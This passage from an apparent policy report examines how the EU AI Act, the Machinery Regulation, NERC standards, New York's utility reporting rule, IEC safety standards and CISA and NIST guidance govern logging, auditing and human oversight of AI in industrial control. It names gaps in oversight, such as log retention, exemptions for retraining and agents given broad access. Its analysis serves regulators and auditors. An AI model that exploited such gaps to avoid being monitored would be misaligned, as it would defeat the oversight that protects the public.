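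| Safety | Manage risks throughout the system's life; achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk |

The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't list the fields that an infrastructure log must contain. Six months of retention is also short for a major investigation. ENTSO-E's panel spent more than ten months on the Iberian blackout, and if an investigator first asked for AI logs in the seventh month, the plant might already have lawfully deleted them.

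The EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, so closed-loop AI remains lawful. Providers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor. Once the rules apply, a provider will have at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The 2026 amendment postponed the duties in the table from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October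 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterward without meeting the new requirements. For example, a vendor that first sells a pressure-protection system to a private gas company in November 2027 could install the same system at 200 more private sites in 2029 without meeting the Act's logging duty at any of them.

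A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The preamble doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. If retraining counts, vendors will have a reason to avoid it and tolerate model drift.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers makers of machines with moving parts, such as presses, robots and packaging lines, so it affects factories more than power grids.

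The EU Machinery Regulation's rules on records are in some respects stronger than the AI Act's. If a safety function has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for one year. A log of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Authorities can ask for both to check compliance. An auditor could therefore find out which software version a press was running three years ago, but the data explaining why it stopped on a particular occasion might be gone.

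An outside body must also assess such a safety function. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. "Self-evolving" clearly describes a controller that keeps learning in use, but whether it also covers a neural network that engineers trained once and then froze is debatable.

The 2026 amendment exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct duties. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements, including those on logs and human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. On the same date, the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to AI safety components in other regulated products, such as pressure equipment.

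### North American grid standards

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and Canadian provinces adopt them through their own procedures. The standards cover the high-voltage grid and large power stations but generally leave out local distribution networks.

The critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards focus on computers whose failure or misuse could harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. They would probably cover an AI that controls voltage in real time. They might not cover CAISO's agents, which review the next day's outage requests, even though a bad recommendation could cause trouble the following afternoon.

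The standards sort the covered systems by impact. For high-impact systems, the operator must record which software versions are installed and approve changes to them. It must also log events such as logins, failed access attempts and detected malicious code, and keep these logs for at least 90 days where technically feasible. An auditor could use these logs to establish that an AI's account was logged in when a wrong command went out. The security standards don't specifically require a log of the forecast that led to the command.

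A vendor's new model would normally appear in the version records. However, a model that retrains itself might keep the same version number while its behaviour changes, and it is unclear whether the operator would have to record that as a change.

NERC's separate personnel standards require certified operators in the control rooms that run the high-voltage grid. A utility therefore can't leave those posts to an AI agent, but the operators don't have to approve every automated action.

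NERC's latest "AI" standards address AI as a consumer of electricity, not its use in industrial control. Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026) reports that they would apply to data centres and other computing loads of at least 50 megawatts, connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In mid-October, the standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators.

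US water systems have far fewer federal security duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, and to certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. Braham, Minnesota, where a pump stopped during the July attacks, is below that threshold.

### New York's AI reports

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission decided to require the state's utilities to report on their AI use twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the rule as one of the first of its kind in the country. Each utility must explain how it uses AI and state whether the model is classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, in mid-November.

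New York's audit of AI use covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Known uses include facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). The regulators' concerns include privacy and models that invent information.

The reports could give a regulator the adoption figures that are mostly missing elsewhere, but a list of AI systems doesn't make their decisions auditable. One expert quoted in Utility Dive's *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026) believes most utilities could not work out what an AI system had read and done, or why. The commission could test this opinion by picking a system from each report and asking the utility to reconstruct one decision.

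### Safety and security standards

Four international documents cover most of the relevant engineering practice:

| Document | Whom it covers | Records | Safety and oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Makers of electronic safety systems in any industry | Evidence linking each safety requirement to the design, code and tests | Four safety integrity levels, with stricter methods at each | Standard; voluntary unless a law, permit or contract refers to it |
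| IEC 61511 | Designers and users of SISs in the process industries | Tests, failures, changes and real demands on the SIS | Independence from ordinary controls; regular tests; trained staff | Same |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Plant owners, integrators and suppliers | Security events and configuration changes, with time, source and result | Separate network zones; controlled access; four security levels | Same |
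| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Engineers who combine AI with functional safety | None required | Describes uses of AI, their risks and possible methods | Technical report from 2024; contains no requirements |

Regulators can give such standards legal force indirectly. US workplace safety rules require chemical plants with large quantities of hazardous substances to show that their equipment follows good engineering practice, and the regulator has recognised the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice.

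IEC 61511 requires plants to compare the actual number of demands on their SIS with the number they assumed. This would expose an AI that triggers the SIS more often than expected. The standard also forbids engineers from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. Even if the invented works believed that its AI had reduced such failures to 0.05 a year, it couldn't use that figure in its safety calculations.

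At its higher security levels, ISA/IEC 62443 requires a control system to be able to prove whether a particular person took an action. It extends this requirement to software processes only at the highest level. This leaves a gap for AI agents, because a system can meet a lower level without being able to prove which program changed a setpoint.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses AI most directly. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly, for example by changing how often the SIS has to act. The digester controller is in the indirect group. TR 5469 also sorts AI into three classes: AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. ISO and IEC planned its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts that cover requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical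 specification, TS 22440 can set requirements but ranks below a full international standard.

CISA and ASD's ACSC note that international AI standards are broadly designed for IT. They recommend three documents from the European standards body ETSI on securing AI, and advise operators to check how far each applies to OT.

### Where a learning system fits badly

IEC 61508 assumes that engineers write down a safety requirement, design a program to meet it and test the result. In a conventional program, an assessor can then trace a requirement such as "close the valve above 8 bar" to the line of code that implements it, but a neural network has no such line.

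Testing can't easily fill this gap. At safety integrity level 3, a system that acts only occasionally must have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when it is called on. To show this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive representative demands without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They would have to repeat the tests after each retraining, so a plant that retrained its system monthly would need about 36,000 tests a year.

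The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Engineers can still do so if they justify it to an assessor. IEC 61511 is written for safety instrumented system (SIS) programs in restricted languages, which are easier to check. It refers anyone who uses a general-purpose language to IEC 61508. A neural network in an SIS would therefore face the stricter rules of IEC 61508.

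The standards fit AI better when it stays outside the safety instrumented system (SIS). Engineers can then treat the AI as an unreliable part of the ordinary controls and certify a simple SIS that doesn't depend on it.

### The "bright-line criteria"

Some suppliers want a simpler rule about which AI may act by itself. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes one, based on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and its cybersecurity alliance set up a working group to support the research, with participants from companies such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. The briefing is not an official ISA position. It offers regulators these criteria:

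| Importance of the controlled system | Generative AI | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as high-impact grid systems and nuclear safety systems | Guides the operator, who decides | May act by itself |
| Middle | Informs the operator, who decides | May act by itself |
| Lowest | May take limited actions by itself | May act by itself |

The briefing draws its bright line between the top two rows. But both of those rows require a person to make the decision, so in practice the rule for generative AI changes between the middle and bottom rows.

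The argument rests on determinism, which means that a system always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it on that basis. According to the briefing, some experts see 20,000 lines of code as the most that formal proof methods can handle. Software in US nuclear plants had passed that size by the early 2010s, and many licence applications to the nuclear regulator relied on performance testing rather than formal proof. For certain extremely high-impact systems, engineers also put a simple, fully testable device around the complex one, like the limiter at the invented works. Generative AI is far more complex than these systems, and its answers to the same input can vary.

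However, a deterministic system can be consistently wrong. In one of the briefing's fictional examples, an operator relies on a machine-learning forecast to decide how much power an electric-car charging station may draw. The forecast is too high, and the overloaded line disconnects. The forecasting method is deterministic and a person makes the decision, so the arrangement meets the criteria but still fails. The briefing suggests checking such decisions against live SCADA data.

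The criteria are also more permissive than official advice. They would let machine learning act by itself even in advanced safety instrumented systems, whereas CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by any AI without a human in the loop. Their advantage is that an inspector could apply them quickly. According to the briefing, the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest, and regulations typically bind plant owners but not their suppliers.

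### Government guidance

The main guidance on AI in OT is the set of joint principles that CISA and ASD's ACSC published on 3 December 2025. The NSA and the FBI joined them, as did the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The document is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It advises them to:

1. understand AI and its risks
2. consider whether AI suits the particular OT task
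3. establish governance and testing
4. build oversight and failsafes into the system.

NSA (2025) summarises the second principle as using AI only when its benefits clearly outweigh its risks. The agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical plant that plans to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the plant sets targets, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also limits data collection to 80% of the network's capacity and requires that false alarms be rare. An auditor could later compare the results with these figures.

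When the agencies say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, they mean functional safety decisions, such as whether to trip a reactor. This doesn't by itself rule out a language model that adjusts an oxygen setpoint, although the advice on active control still applies. The agencies also state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and warn that some AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

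Newer guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is stricter. It limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and advises organisations never to give them broad or unrestricted access. CISA's short announcement includes the advice on access but omits the task limit, so an operator who reads only the announcement could miss it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest that organisations consider eliminating a low-value task before giving it to an agent. The agencies acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature.

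NIST has started work on a profile that would apply its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. A concept note by Sheh and Stanley, dated 7 April 2026, outlines the profile, which would cover deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation, and help operators state their requirements to vendors. The note sets no requirements. On the project's web page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work.

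NIST wants the finished profile to give operators "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". One of its examples is an agent that responds to cyberattacks autonomously, with tested and verified guardrails. Such an agent might disconnect a controller that runs a pump, which is not a low-risk task. NIST's plans could therefore support a project that the guidance from CISA and the NSA warns against.

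The two positions are compatible if the restriction applies for now and NIST's profile eventually sets out the evidence needed to relax it. The profile would have to state which tests are sufficient for which tasks. Until it does, the stricter advice seems the better default for agents that can act on a plant, because accidents can't be undone and an operator can widen an agent's permissions later.

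### What an inspector could demand today

Suppose the invented wastewater works is in the United States and an inspector is investigating the breach that followed the 03:10 setpoint change. Under the standard federal permit conditions, the works must keep its monitoring data and sensor calibration records for at least three years. The inspector can use these records to show that the treated water contained too much ammonium and that staff had calibrated the sensor. The conditions don't mention the forecast of 40 kg per hour, the model version or the optimiser's relaxed limit. The inspector can ask for records of these, but the works may not have kept any.

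Inspectors elsewhere can already ask for other useful records:

- At a US chemical plant covered by the workplace safety rules, they can ask for the written assessment and approval of a change to process technology, which would normally include a new closed-loop controller.
- At a plant that has to follow IEC 61511, they can check the number of demands on the SIS since the AI took over, and the evidence that the AI can't alter the SIS.
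- At a major grid control centre, they can examine software versions, change approvals, security logs and operators' certificates.
- At larger energy and water companies in the EU, they can review the cybersecurity measures required under the NIS2 directive, and the company must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

None of these rules guarantees a complete record of an AI decision. The AI Act will come closest, but only for high-risk systems, and the optimisers already running in plants may never be classed as high-risk. The rules on changes rarely state whether retraining a model counts as a change. These rules also do not require a plant to prove that its operators could run the process by hand for two days.

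Access to a vendor's records also depends largely on the contract. NERC's supply-chain standard requires grid operators to plan for security when they buy equipment, but it doesn't prescribe contract terms or hold the operator responsible if the vendor breaks them.

A regulator could close part of this gap without a new AI law. The works' discharge permit could require it to keep the inputs, model version, limits and output for every closed-loop setpoint change for three years, as it already does with calibration records. At one decision an hour, these records would take up about half a gigabyte. The permit could also require the works to use them to reconstruct one night of the inspector's choice each year. This would show whether the records are good enough before a breach makes them necessary.
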